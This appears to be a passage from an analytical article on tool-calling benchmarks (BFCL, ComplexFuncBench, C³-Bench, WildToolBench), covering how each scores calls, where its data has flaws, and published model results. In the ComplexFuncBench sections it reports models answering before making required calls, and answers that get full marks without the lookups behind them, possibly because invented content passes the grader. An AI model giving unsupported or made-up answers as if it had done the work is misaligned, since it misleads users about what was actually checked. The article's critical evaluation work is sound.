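The first multi-turn scores, from September 2024, aren't a sound baseline for later ones. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025) lists more than ten corrections to the multi-turn data, services and reference answers between the launch and January 2025, along with the two changes to the treatment of missing information. An unchanged model could have gained or lost points over those months. In their July 2025 paper, Patil and colleagues reported that the best models did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long sequences of actions.

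Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall version 4 score of 77.47 percent and a multi-turn score of 68.38 on the official leaderboard. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, which tracks the leaderboard, still listed 77.5 as the highest overall score on 26 October 2026. More recent multi-turn results come from researchers who ran the benchmark's March 2026 release themselves.

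| Model | Study | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | Kovalenko and Redchych, November 2026 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Kovalenko and Redchych, November 2026 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Kovalenko and Redchych, November 2026 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
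| GPT-5.6 Sol | Dai and Huang, tested August 2026 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 36.2 | 42.5 | 46.6 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from 80 tasks per category, and the other models' figures come from all 200. Liu and Han measured 34.0 percent for GPT-5.4 across all 800 tasks, in runs from May and June 2026.

This table does not rank models by general ability. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores above Claude Sonnet 5.5 and far above GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably partly because BFCL favours models that keep making calls and stay close to the reference. Llama-xLAM-2-8B asked no questions in three of the four categories.

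The strongest models of late 2026 are also missing. Kovalenko and Redchych had a budget of $100 for commercial models and estimated that one full run would cost $87 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $193 with Claude Fable 5.1, so they tested neither.

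## How does ComplexFuncBench score arguments that come from earlier results?

ComplexFuncBench uses functions from Booking.com, where prices and offers change constantly. Unlike BFCL's simulated market, which always returns the same share price, a live flight search may return a different cheapest flight every day, which changes the right arguments for the next call. Zhong and colleagues therefore stored a response for every reference call. When a model makes an equivalent call, the scorer returns the stored response, so the annotators know in advance which token or arrival time the model should use next.

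### One hundred templates, one thousand requests

The benchmark has 43 functions for hotels, flights, car rental, attractions and taxis. Its 1,000 requests need 3.26 steps and 5.07 calls on average. Hotels, flights, car rental and attractions have 150 requests each, and the other 400 combine several areas, such as flights and taxis.

Many of the arguments appear only in earlier results. A traveller who wants a hotel with a pool and free wifi won't mention "facility::433" or "facility::107", the codes that the hotel search needs for those features. The model has to find the codes by calling another function that lists the filters. Some identifiers are almost 600 characters long, and the model may have to find them in service responses as long as a novel.

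Zhong and colleagues built the dataset in three stages:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 1,000 requests and tried to make the right calls for each. Many of its attempts failed at the first step.
2. Senior annotators chose 100 requests for which GPT-4o's calls were relatively complete. They clarified the wording, corrected the calls and kept the shortest sequence that fully answered the request.
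3. GPT-4o turned each of the 100 requests into nine more by changing details such as cities, dates and numbers of guests. Junior annotators filled in the new arguments.

In the second stage, the annotators also removed ambiguity. In one example, a user wants the best flight from Sydney to Melbourne. The location search for Sydney returned the Australian airport and one in Nova Scotia, and GPT-4o searched for flights from both. The annotators deleted the Nova Scotia airport from the stored response. They also deleted the individual Melbourne airports and left only the city, so that only one flight search was correct. Where two functions could do the same job, such as finding a city's coordinates, they removed one.

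This makes scoring fairer, but it also removes some of the work a real assistant would have to do, such as recognising that a traveller to Melbourne probably isn't starting in Nova Scotia. ComplexFuncBench still tests choices that the request determines, such as finding the cheapest flight, but not choices that require common sense or asking the user.

The same example seems to have a wrong date in its reference call. The user asks for one night from 15 December, but the reference hotel search gives 20 December as the departure date, which was the end of the trip in the original wording of the request. A model that wrote 16 December would be right but would differ from the reference. The error may be only in the paper's printed example. If it is also in the dataset, the nine variants could share it, since the junior annotators worked from the same template.

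### From a call to a verdict

The scorer, ComplexEval, runs alongside the model and handles each step as follows:

1. **Check the format.** The function must be available, the required parameters must be there, and their types must be right. If not, the model gets a specific error message, for example that a parameter should be text but was a decimal number.
2. **Pair the calls.** The scorer pairs each remaining call with the reference call that it most resembles, with no reference call used twice.
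3. **Compare each pair.** Two calls are equivalent if they are identical, if the service returns identical responses to them, or if GPT-4o decides that they mean the same.
4. **Send a response.** An equivalent call gets the stored response. Any other call gets a general message saying that it isn't correct and that the model should check for problems.
5. **Update the reference list.** The scorer removes the calls that found a match and adds those for the next step.

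The process repeats until the model writes its final answer.

**Pairing.** A model may write several calls at once, so the scorer has to match each one to a reference call. A small language model converts every call into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the scorer measures how similar each written call's embedding is to each reference call's. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

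The highest total doesn't always keep the best individual pair together. Suppose the reference looks up Sydney and Melbourne, while the model looks up Sydney and Newcastle. With these invented similarities, the algorithm would split up two identical calls:

| Model's call | Similarity to the Sydney reference | Similarity to the Melbourne reference |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Sydney | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Look up Newcastle | 0.98 | 0.92 |

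Pairing Sydney with Sydney gives a total of 1.00 + 0.92 = 1.92. The other arrangement gives 0.97 + 0.98 = 1.95, so the algorithm chooses it and both calls fail. Such a combination of scores is probably rare, and the model can recover by making the Sydney call again on its own.

ComplexFuncBench treats two calls as equivalent if they return identical responses. If a hotel search defaults to one adult, a call that states one adult and a call that omits the number will return the same hotels. Comparing responses means nobody has to list the accepted variations in advance, as BFCL's annotators must.

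However, the comparison depends on a live service. According to zai-org's *Complex Function Calling Benchmark (ComplexFuncBench)*, the project's code page, testers need a subscription to the Booking.com functions. The instructions for creating variants limited dates to November and December 2024, which have passed. If the service returns the same error for every past date, searches for two different days could look equivalent. If the scorer compares a new response with an old stored one, hardly anything will match and GPT-4o will have to decide more cases. Anyone comparing a 2026 score with the original results needs to know how the tester handled this comparison.

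GPT-4o compares the two calls using the function descriptions and the conversation so far. ComplexFuncBench instructs it to accept translations, abbreviations such as "NY" for "New York", place names with or without the country, and omitted default values. It also instructs GPT-4o to accept parameters in any order, with `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` as the example. Order doesn't matter in addition, but swapping the two cities in a flight search reverses the trip. The effect on scores is probably small, because the benchmark's calls name their arguments.

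Each call on the list of reference calls stays there until the model makes a matching call, so the model can make two independent calls together or separately, in either order. It usually can't make a call before the step where that call appears in the reference, because the call isn't on the list yet.

In its explanation, ComplexFuncBench adds the next step's calls after at least one match, but its pseudocode adds them after every round. Under the pseudocode, a model whose flight search failed could still get credit for a taxi call if it guessed the airport and time correctly.

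### The travel request under ComplexEval

In the request for a flight to New York, the list at first contains only the flight search. Once the model has made that call correctly, the list contains the details call and the taxi call. The table shows how ComplexFuncBench would score some possible calls.

| What the model does | What the scorer does |
|---|---|
| Searches for flights on 23 December | Accepts the call and returns the stored flights |
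| Searches for flights on 24 December | Rejects the call, because the user wants the day before |
| Looks up the LaGuardia flight with the exact token | Accepts the call |
| Searches for a taxi at 23:00 from "LaGuardia", without the word "Airport" | Probably accepts the call, through identical responses or GPT-4o |
| Searches for the taxi first and looks up the flight in the next step | Accepts both calls |
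| Chooses the Kennedy flight and searches for a taxi there at 14:00 | Rejects both calls |

In real use, Booking.com would accept both Kennedy calls in the last row without any sign that the model had chosen the more expensive flight. ComplexEval returns an error message, so the model can check again and choose the right one. Some successes may therefore depend on a warning that a live service wouldn't give. Zhong and colleagues include error messages to test whether models can correct themselves, but they don't report how many runs succeeded only because of these messages.

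The same message can also mislead a model that is doing well. For example, a model might look up the baggage rules for both flights before recommending one. The scorer would reject the Kennedy lookup as incorrect, although it is harmless and arguably helpful. The model could still pass if the message didn't stop it from choosing the right flight.

A bigger problem arises when a model takes a different route to the answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a request can have several valid routes, but the scorer has only the shortest one and withholds the results of calls outside it. Removing overlapping functions makes alternative routes less common but doesn't rule them out. C³-Bench uses a tree of valid sequences to handle variation in order.

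### Two scores for the calls and two for the answer

The success rate is the share of requests that the model completes, which under this procedure means that every reference call has found a match by the time the model answers. Call accuracy gives partial credit:

call accuracy = correct calls in all requests ÷ total calls in all requests

The paper doesn't specify whether the total is the number of reference calls or the number of calls the model made. The first reading seems more natural, and under it extra wrong calls would not lower the score.

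GPT-4o also grades the final answer's completeness and correctness, each from 0 to 2. A completeness score of 0 means the answer covers none of what the user asked for, 1 means some of it and 2 means all of it. The correctness score measures how far the answer agrees with the responses the model received.

GPT-4o grades completeness from only the request and the answer, so only the correctness grade could expose an invented answer. The completeness instructions include a sample answer that names the Louvre as the most popular museum in Paris and gets full marks, with no evidence that the model looked anything up.

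### What the first tests found

Zhong and colleagues tested 12 models for their January 2025 paper. These are some of the results:

| Model | Success rate (%) | Call accuracy (%) | Completeness (0–2) | Correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 79.3 | 1.84 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 80.6 | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| GLM-4-Long | 57.1 | 76.4 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8 | 69.5 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
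| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.1 | 58.3 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.0 | 11.9 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

All of these models are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly useful for what they reveal about the benchmark.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by only five requests in a thousand. Its lead came from the 400 mixed requests, where it succeeded on 57.0 percent and GPT-4o on 42.8 percent. If the five categories had been weighted equally, GPT-4o would have led by about four points. Third-place GLM-4-Long was made by Zhipu AI, which also helped create the benchmark.

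Zhong and colleagues attribute Llama's low score to calls in the wrong order and invented arguments. But GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model from Zhipu, scored 9.4 percent, more than double the 405-billion-parameter Llama's score, so Llama may also have had trouble with the call format.

**Wrong argument values were the most common error.** They made up a significant share of the errors in all four models that Zhong and colleagues examined closely, and 78.8 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's. Filter codes and flight lists for multi-stop trips were especially difficult. GLM-4-Long got more than 40 percent of the filter codes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often copied the wrong token, apparently because it misunderstood which offer the user wanted.

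Models also answered before making all the required calls, which accounted for about a fifth of the errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

**Correct calls didn't guarantee a complete answer.** GPT-4o nearly tied for the highest success rate but had the lowest completeness score of the five closed models, at 1.66 out of 2. Since an incomplete answer loses one or two points, between 17 and 34 percent of its answers must have been incomplete. Stopping early is unlikely to be the main reason, because it made up a similar share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors, but Claude scored 1.84. GPT-4o may have found information and then left it out of its answers.

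**A model could also give a good answer without completing the required calls.** Qwen2.5-72B's average scores imply that at least 80 percent of its answers got full marks for completeness and at least 75 percent got full marks for correctness, so at least 55 percent got full marks on both. But the model completed the required calls for only 40.1 percent of requests. At least about 15 percent of its runs therefore failed to complete the calls but still produced an answer with full marks on both.

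In those runs, the model lacked the result of at least one reference call. Either the call wasn't necessary for a good answer, or GPT-4o missed a gap or made-up information in the answer when grading it. The published averages don't separate these two cases, but reading a sample of the runs would show which occurred.

ComplexFuncBench's success rate doesn't penalize extra steps, though they would matter to a company that pays for each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 4.47 steps where the shortest route averaged 3.05, while GPT-4o averaged 3.25 against 3.02. Some extra steps may come from making parallel calls one at a time, and others from retries.

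### Why errors cluster

GPT-4o got 80.55 percent of calls right. If each call were an independent event with that chance of success, the chance of getting an average request entirely right would be

0.8055^5.07 ≈ 0.33

Its actual success rate was 60.5 percent. The same gap appears in every category, so mixing easy and hard categories isn't the only cause.

| Category | Calls per request | GPT-4o's call accuracy (%) | Success if calls were independent (%) | Actual success (%) |
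|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 4.29 | 82.0 | 43 | 70.0 |
| Flights | 5.33 | 85.5 | 43 | 65.3 |
| Car rental | 4.57 | 86.9 | 53 | 72.0 |
| Attractions | 3.60 | 87.6 | 62 | 82.0 |
| Mixed | 6.00 | 75.1 | 18 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o's errors were therefore concentrated in fewer requests than random errors would be. If call accuracy counts reference calls, the model missed about 986 of 5,070 calls across 395 failed requests, or about 2.5 per failed request.

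Dependencies are an obvious cause. A model that never gets the flight search right has no token for the details call and no arrival time for the taxi, so it misses all three calls because of one mistake. A model that gets only the taxi time wrong misses one. Call accuracy therefore depends partly on how early a mistake comes. Some requests are also hard throughout, and a model that stops early misses every remaining call.

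Because of this clustering, multiplying call accuracies is a risky way to estimate success on a longer task. For GPT-4o, the estimate would have been far too low.

### How much the thousand requests can prove

The ten requests from each template use the same sequence of functions and differ only in their details, so a model that misuses a filter function may fail all ten for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues expanded the templates to make the results more stable, which should help, but the benchmark still contains only 100 different problems.

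A standard formula shows how much this matters. For a success rate *p*, *N* requests and groups of *m* related requests, the standard error is roughly

√[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) ]

Here *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. For GPT-4o, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points if *ρ* is 0, 3.6 points if it is 0.5 and 4.9 points if it is 1. Zhong and colleagues don't report the agreement within templates, so the true standard error is unknown. Comparing two models on the same requests removes some of the uncertainty, but the four-point gap between first and third place is weak evidence of a real difference.

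Another concern is that GPT-4o was one of the models tested, but it also drafted the requests, helped decide whether calls were equivalent and graded the answers. Its most plausible advantage comes from the choice of templates. The annotators selected requests for which GPT-4o had already produced fairly complete calls, so requests it failed on at the first step were less likely to enter the benchmark.

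There is less sign that GPT-4o favoured its own answers, since it gave itself the lowest completeness score among the closed models. It could still be an inaccurate judge, and LLM judges can be unstable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* warns that GPT-4o often mis-scores answers on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a conversation, and that a reasoning model graded them better. That warning may not apply here, because comparing two function calls is a narrower task. But Zhong and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o agreed with human judges or how many calls passed only because of its decision.

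### Scores since January 2025

OpenAI published further results on the text version in April 2025. A newer GPT-4o scored 66.5 percent, GPT-4.1 scored 65.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 63.0. The reasoning models did worse, with 47.6 percent for o1 and 17.6 for o3-mini, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Two months later, Tencent reported 61.2 percent for its Hunyuan-A13B and between 13.9 and 29.2 percent for its four smaller models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

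Companies have since used the benchmark to test voice assistants, converting the written requests into synthetic speech and leaving the functions and references unchanged. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) reports 66.5 percent for gpt-realtime, up from 49.7 percent for its predecessor. Amazon tested Nova 2 Sonic against two competitors in late 2025. In March 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) reported the highest score so far.

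| Voice model | Tester | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Google | 90.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, December 2025 | Google | 71.5 |
| gpt-realtime | OpenAI | 66.5 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Amazon | 65.2 |
| gpt-realtime | Amazon | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, September 2025 | Amazon | 3.5 |

The two results for gpt-realtime differ by almost 38 points. Amazon explains that it found no way to make the model call several functions at once. It also says the September Gemini model rarely called a function after the first message but would after a follow-up question. That model's score of 3.5 percent therefore reflects when it starts to act more than whether it can pass a token from one call to the next. Scores from different testers are a poor basis for ranking voice models.

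Google's 90.8 percent is easier to interpret because the company tested both the new model and its predecessor, using synthetic speech and the published scorer. The 19-point rise is strong evidence of improvement on these requests. However, a score this high leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish better models, especially if some of the remaining failures come from faulty references.

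McNamara, Robertson and TN (2026) provide some support from a different dataset. They converted ConFETTI's conversations into speech with varied speakers and background noise, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live again came first of seven models, scoring 70.4.

A spoken ComplexFuncBench request is still much simpler than a phone call, because the user makes the whole request at once and nobody interrupts or changes their mind. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a harder test called τ-voice, in which the agent has to hold a live conversation. Leading voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of τ-voice tasks with clean audio, while GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text.

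Results for the original text version have become scarce. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed only seven models for ComplexFuncBench, none of them released that year. It ranked Nova 2 Sonic's spoken result alongside text scores, although the two tests differ.

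## How does C³-Bench test the order of calls and the memory of earlier tasks?

C³-Bench works out every order in which the required calls could succeed and accepts any of them, whereas ComplexFuncBench accepts only one route to each answer. C³-Bench also tests whether a model can use facts from earlier in a conversation.

C³-Bench has four types of task: those that need one call, several calls, no call, or a call after a clarifying question. Every task after the first depends on something earlier in the conversation, whereas most tasks in BFCL v3 stand alone.

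Tencent's language models drafted the requests, calls and function results. Five human experts then corrected the drafts. The function descriptions come from a public collection of about 1,600 functions, but the functions don't run.

### Listing every valid order

The clearest example comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, describe a user who wants a presentation about the year's most popular film. The model has four functions:

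- Function 0 creates an empty presentation.
- Function 1 fetches a ranking of popular films.
- Function 2 fetches details about a film, and needs the ranking from function 1.
- Function 3 turns the details into slides, and needs both the presentation from function 0 and the details from function 2.

Scoring such a task takes three stages:

1. **Mark the dependencies.** Human annotators record which calls need which others, whether for a value or for a logical reason.
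2. **List the valid orders.** A program does this by topological sorting, which puts each item after everything it depends on. At each step the program finds all the calls that could now run, and tries every combination of them, because a model can make independent calls together.
3. **Follow the model.** The valid orders form a tree in which each branch is a possible next step. After a valid call, the scorer removes the branches that the model can no longer take. A call that fits no remaining branch fails the task.

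The presentation has five valid paths. The table shows which of them remain possible if the model calls function 1 alone and then function 0 alone.

| Valid path | Steps | After the call to 1 | After the call to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1, then 2, then 3 | 4 | Closed | Closed |
| 1, then 0, then 2, then 3 | 4 | Open | Open |
| 1, then 2, then 0, then 3 | 4 | Open | Closed |
| 0 and 1 together, then 2, then 3 | 3 | Closed | Closed |
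| 1, then 0 and 2 together, then 3 | 3 | Open | Closed |

Only one path is left, so the model must now call function 2 and then function 3. It can still pass, but it will need four steps. It could have finished in three if it had created the presentation and fetched the film's details together in its second step.

The number of valid orders grows quickly when calls don't depend on each other. In one C³-Bench task, a teacher wants a definition, example sentences, the pronunciation and pictures for the word "innovation". These four independent calls have 75 valid arrangements, and the shortest is to make all four at once. It would be impractical for annotators to list every arrangement by hand, but they can easily record that no call depends on another.

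It is unclear which paths the listing program keeps. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give its pseudocode in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, which presents a later version called WildToolBench. The program keeps a path if its length equals either the number of calls or the annotated length. If "length" means the number of steps, the program would keep paths where the teacher's four calls are made one at a time or all together, but drop paths where they are made in two pairs. The accompanying explanation describes a list of all valid paths, so the problem may only be in the notation.

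The tree contains only the required calls so, unlike in BFCL v3, a harmless extra lookup can make a model fail a task.

### Progress and efficiency

C³-Bench divides tasks with several calls into three groups. In a parallel task, like the teacher's, no call depends on another. In a serial task, each call depends on the one before it. For example, when a user asks about a national park in Rwanda, the model has to search for the park's ID before it can fetch the details. A mixed task, like the presentation, has both dependent and independent calls.

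Two further measures describe how a model handled these tasks. **Accomplish progress** gives partial credit for tasks with dependencies:

accomplish progress = correct points reached on valid paths ÷ all points on those paths

Suppose a model fetches the film ranking and the film's details, then tries to make slides without first creating a presentation. It has made two of the four calls correctly, so its progress on that task is 50 percent. The published percentages are consistent with adding up all the serial and mixed tasks into one total of 597 points, so a long task affects the result more than a short one.

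The **optimal path rate** measures efficiency:

optimal path rate = tasks completed in the fewest possible steps ÷ all parallel and mixed tasks

Serial tasks don't count here, because they have only one valid order and so offer no steps to save.

### What the dependency tests found

Yu and colleagues tested 49 models for their May 2025 paper. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for tasks with several calls. All of these models are now old.

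| Model | Parallel | Serial | Mixed | Accomplish progress | Optimal path rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.60 | 25.00 | 20.24 | 46.06 | 43.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 54.14 | 25.00 | 16.67 | 40.37 | 40.66 |
| GPT-4o | 53.50 | 31.25 | 21.43 | 45.06 | 41.08 |
| o1 | 50.96 | 12.50 | 21.43 | 37.35 | 39.83 |
| ToolACE2-8B | 47.77 | 31.25 | 20.24 | 43.72 | 21.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.95 | 62.50 | 25.00 | 63.65 | 0.00 |

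Yu and colleagues report that dependencies between calls reduce accuracy by 28.7 percent, by which they appear to mean percentage points. The models in their main table average 46.6 percent on parallel tasks, 23.6 percent on serial tasks and 14.3 percent on mixed tasks. The decline relative to the parallel score would be about 60 percent.

The serial average is weak evidence because there are so few serial tasks. Every serial score is a multiple of 6.25 percent, which is one task in 16. The other percentages fit 157 parallel tasks and 84 mixed ones. (That makes 257 in all, although the paper gives 256, so the tables may count one task twice.)

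The mixed tasks are more numerous, and dependencies may not be the only thing that makes them hard. They have about 6.5 scored points each, compared with 3.3 for the serial tasks. A model that got each call right 90 percent of the time would complete 73 percent of tasks with three independent calls, but only 53 percent of tasks with six. The groups may also differ in their functions and in how much the model must recall from earlier in the conversation.

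A better test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in the dependency. For example, one version of the national park request could include the park's ID and the other could require the model to look it up, with the same number of calls in both. Without such pairs, the 28.7 points are best read as the gap between two kinds of task. Dependencies probably account for some of that gap, since the model must read one result correctly before it can write the next call.

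Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 10 of the 16 serial tasks, twice as many as GPT-4o, but its optimal path rate, which excludes serial tasks, was 0. On parallel tasks, it usually made its calls one at a time. That order is valid in the tree, so Claude still completed 69 of the 157 tasks, but never by the shortest path.

Making one call at a time may even have helped on the serial tasks, because it prevents a model from putting a dependent call in the same step as the call it depends on. But with only 16 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's 62.5 percent runs from about 39 to 82 percent, so its true lead over the other models could be much smaller.

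Yu and colleagues explain the zero by saying that Claude 3.7 can't make parallel calls. It would be more accurate to say that it rarely does, since its optimal path rate in another run of the same tasks was 0.41 percent, or one task in 241. The later WildToolBench results show the same pattern in OpenAI's o3 (0.41 percent) and o4-mini (0 percent), while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 42.74 percent.

Evidence from DeepSeek-V3.2 also suggests that habit or setup is the cause. *CaveAgent* (2026) reports that this model scored 53.1 percent on 1,000 single-turn BFCL tasks when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for parallel calls. Of those tasks, 400 need several calls at once. The score rose to 94.0 percent when the model could write Python code instead of structured calls.

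The same habit therefore makes a model fail a task in BFCL's parallel categories but only lowers its efficiency score in C³-Bench. It makes a user with several lookups wait longer but doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Facts that the user doesn't repeat

In the memory test, the model has to carry out the last task in a conversation of two to four tasks. It sees the earlier user messages and the correct replies, but not the calls that produced those replies. This history contains a fact that the model needs for the last task. The table gives an example of each kind of hidden fact and the number of tests for each, calculated from the published percentages.

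| Where the fact is | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the new message | After asking about Chicago's weather this weekend, the user asks about Las Vegas without giving the dates | 240 |
| Behind a reference | After selling 20 items in an online game, the user writes, "Sell 10 more." | 349 |
| Far back in the conversation | The user asks for the train schedule "there" after messages about several stations | 179 |

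Human annotators often made the draft messages less explicit. For example, they changed a full question about the weather in Shanghai to "How about Shanghai?"

The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 51.56 percent of these tests right. Yu and colleagues report that distant facts lower accuracy by an additional 11.0 percent, averaged over all models, and that each added task lowers it by 10.1 percent. Both declines also appear to be in percentage points.

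The effect of a fact's distance is difficult to separate from the effect of conversation length, because a fact can only be far back in a long conversation. Nearly all the tests with distant facts come from conversations with three or four tasks, so some of the 11.0 points may come from the length of the conversation.

The decline, which averages 10.1 points per task, is also uneven. GPT-4o scored 73.83 percent on first tasks, 49.22 on second tasks, 42.58 on third tasks and 38.67 on fourth tasks. Its score fell almost 25 points between the first and second tasks, more than twice the combined drop over the next two. The second task is also the first with a hidden fact, so much of that drop may come from having to find such a fact at all. Using the average to predict scores on a fifth or sixth task would probably overstate the decline.

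### When the reference is doubtful

Some models fail this test by asking a reasonable question. In one conversation, a pilot asks about the weather at San Francisco International Airport and then writes, "Weather alerts, delay information?" GPT-4.1 passed by looking up delays at "SFO" and weather alerts for the region "SFO".

Gemini 2.0 Thinking failed because it asked which airport the pilot meant. That is fair, since the pilot had already named the airport. But o1 also failed, after asking for the region code and suggesting the code of Oakland's air traffic control centre as an example. An airport isn't obviously a weather region, so o1 had some reason to ask. GPT-4.1 may have made a lucky guess.

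Another reference call is wrong. A user wants to mark San Francisco on a map and gives 122.4194 and 37.7749 in separate messages. The reference uses 122.4194 as the latitude, but latitudes only go up to 90. San Francisco is at latitude 37.7749 north and longitude 122.4194 west. If a model put the marker in the right place, its arguments would not match the reference.

Yu and colleagues report that several rounds of review raised the accuracy of the data from 62 percent to 100 percent. The San Francisco call they print as an example shows that at least one mistake remained, but not how common such mistakes are.

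### Showing the model the earlier calls

Yu and colleagues then repeat the memory test, but also give the model the correct calls and results from the earlier tasks. They expected this history to influence some decisions, because a model may copy the pattern in it. For example, after two tasks that needed calls, the model may make another call when it should only answer a question.

For a fair test, C³-Bench covers every sequence of two, three or four tasks that its four task types allow. There are 4² = 16 sequences of two tasks, 4³ = 64 of three and 4⁴ = 256 of four, or 336 in all.

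The results show signs of copying. Watt-8B, a small model trained for function calling, correctly handled 92.19 percent of the tasks that need no call when it couldn't see the earlier calls, and 78.13 percent when it could. But on tasks that need one call, seeing the earlier calls raised its score from 41.02 to 61.72 percent. Seeing them apparently made the model more likely to call functions, whether or not the task required it.

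All 19 models in the detailed results had a higher overall score with the extra history. GPT-4o rose from 43.49 to 48.96 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 37.63 to 47.01. The benchmark's best overall score, 55.34 percent for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, comes from this easier condition.

**Policy transition frequency** is the number of times the task type changes from one task to the next. A conversation with three single-call tasks has a frequency of 0. If the middle task needs several calls instead, the frequency is 2.

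This count is closely tied to the length of the conversation. There are 256 tests of each length, and if each possible sequence is equally common among them, the tests divide up as follows:

| Changes of type | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 84 |
| 1 | 192 | 96 | 36 | 324 |
| 2 | – | 144 | 108 | 252 |
| 3 | – | – | 108 | 108 |

Most tests without a change have only two tasks, while all tests with three changes have four. Accuracy falls in longer conversations anyway, so a lower score after more changes doesn't prove that the changes caused it. Comparing conversations of the same length would be more informative, but only four conversations have four tasks and no change.

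### Volatility and its direction

Two more measures compare each model's results with and without the earlier calls. Here are invented results for a model on the 768 tests:

| | Right with the earlier calls | Wrong with the earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without them** | 400 | 60 |
| **Wrong without them** | 50 | 258 |

The **volatility factor** is the share of tests on which the verdict changed:

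(60 + 50) ÷ 768 ≈ 0.14

The **debiased descent direction** is meant to show whether the changes were mostly for the worse. It divides the number of losses by the number of gains, then divides the result by the share of tests that the model got right both times:

(60 ÷ 50) ÷ (400 ÷ 768) ≈ 2.3

Yu and colleagues divide a second time, by accuracy, to correct for the difficulty of the tests. On a hard set, a model has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to improve, so the ratio of losses to gains tends to be low.

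The correction creates a new problem because it makes the measure depend on how hard the tests are. Suppose a model has ten losses and ten gains in each of two groups of 100 tests, and gets 50 tests right both times in one group but 25 in the other. The measure is 2 in the easier group and 4 in the harder one, even though losses and gains balance in both.

This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that frequent changes of task type affect 68 percent of the models. The paper's evidence is that its debiased descent direction rises with the number of changes. But tests with more changes are also longer and harder, which could explain the rise on its own. The raw counts of losses and gains for each group would be easier to interpret.

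The volatility factor also has a problem, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Yu and colleagues ran the closed models with the providers' default settings, which usually allow some randomness, so a verdict may change between two runs even if the earlier calls have no influence.

The first tasks in the conversations can be used to check this, because they have no earlier calls to show and the model's input should be the same in both conditions. But xLAM-2-32B got 186 of the 256 first tasks right in one run and 178 in the other. Mistral Large went from 180 to 173, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking from 194 to 200. These are net differences, so more verdicts could have changed. Four small open models had identical totals in both runs.

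Random variation therefore accounts for part of some models' volatility. The volatility factor for the first tasks alone would be a good estimate of that part. Running each condition several times would be better, because it would also show how much the other scores vary.

These problems matter less in comparisons between large groups of models. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning models were less sensitive to changes of task type than faster models from the same series, but were more expensive. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by about 5 points but wrote 603 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, compared with 111 for V3.

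### A correct history for every task

C³-Bench gives the model a correct history before each scored task, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they split conversations into turns. This keeps the score for the fourth task independent of the model's performance on the first three, but it also prevents mistakes from building up across tasks.

WildToolBench, a version of C³-Bench, has 256 conversations of four tasks each. Gemini 2.0 Thinking's scores on the first, second, third and fourth tasks match its C³-Bench scores to the hundredth of a point. The two benchmarks therefore seem to use the same conversations, with a correct history before each task.

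WildToolBench adds a score for whole conversations, which a model earns only if it gets all four tasks right. No model exceeded 15 percent. Gemini 2.0 Thinking had the highest score, 14.45 percent. If its four results were independent of each other, the expected score would be

0.7813 × 0.6367 × 0.5195 × 0.5039 ≈ 0.13

The actual score is only slightly higher. Errors cluster much less in C³-Bench than in ComplexFuncBench, probably because the model starts fresh on each task.

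The whole-conversation score is thus the share of conversations in which a model passes four separate tests. It does not measure how often the model would complete a live conversation. A live score could be lower, because an early mistake might mislead the model later, or higher, because a real user might notice the mistake and correct it.

### Scores since May 2025

Yu and colleagues tested 57 models for the April 2026 WildToolBench paper. The newest were from August 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

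| Model | First task (%) | Fourth task (%) | All tasks (%) | Whole conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.13 | 50.39 | 61.04 | 14.45 |
| o3 | 73.83 | 43.75 | 56.93 | 10.16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71.09 | 44.53 | 56.54 | 12.50 |
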